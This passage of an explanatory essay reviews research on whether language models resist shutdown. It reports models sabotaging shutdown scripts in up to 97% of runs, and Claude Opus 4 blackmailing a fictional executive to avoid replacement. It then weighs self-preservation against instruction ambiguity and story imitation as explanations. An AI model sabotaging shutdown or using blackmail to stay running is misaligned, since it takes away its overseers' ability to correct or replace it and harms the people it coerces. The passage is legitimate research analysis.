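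Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind questioned whether this was self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same set-up and found that it treated the maths problems as its main goal. The instructions had included two incompatible demands, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped resisting, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When they removed the conflict and just asked the models to shut down, the models complied.

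The persistence test checks whether a motive remains when the task no longer requires it. A strong wish to stay on should have remained, but in these models the apparent motive did not.

Palisade's fuller paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), reports that some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of runs even when explicitly instructed not to interfere. The rate depended on how clearly and strongly the prompt stated that instruction, and on where the instruction appeared. Models obeyed it less when it was in the system prompt, which normally carries the developer's standing instructions.

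The rate also depended on how strongly the prompt evoked self-preservation, for example by stating that the model would never run again. Unfinished maths problems alone don't easily explain this. A model might treat permanent shutdown as a greater threat to the task than a pause, but being told it will never run again could also prompt it to imitate the many stories about machines that refuse to die. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

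In *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic tested a situation closer to the case of the capable replacement. They had 16 models act as email agents at fictional companies. In one scenario, a model learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. When the company's new direction also conflicted with the model's assigned goal, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. No model did so in control runs with neither a conflict nor a threat of replacement.

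The most informative condition threatened the model with replacement but involved no conflict of goals. The emails said that the new model would share the old one's goals, so staying on should have done little to serve them. Blackmail became much less common, but most models still did it sometimes. The drop suggests that much of the motive depended on the assigned goal. The remaining blackmail could reflect a learned wish to continue, but a model might also have doubted that its replacement would pursue the same goals, in which case staying on was still a means to the assigned goal.

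A third possibility is that the scenario prompted the behaviour. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they put the affair and the replacement close together, which may have made blackmail unusually salient. A model trained on many thrillers could continue the plot without having any goal that lasts beyond it. Varying the goal does not rule this out, so researchers would also have to vary the story. For instance, they could give the model the same threat and the same goals, but with no blackmail material in the emails, and record whether it used any other means to avoid being replaced.
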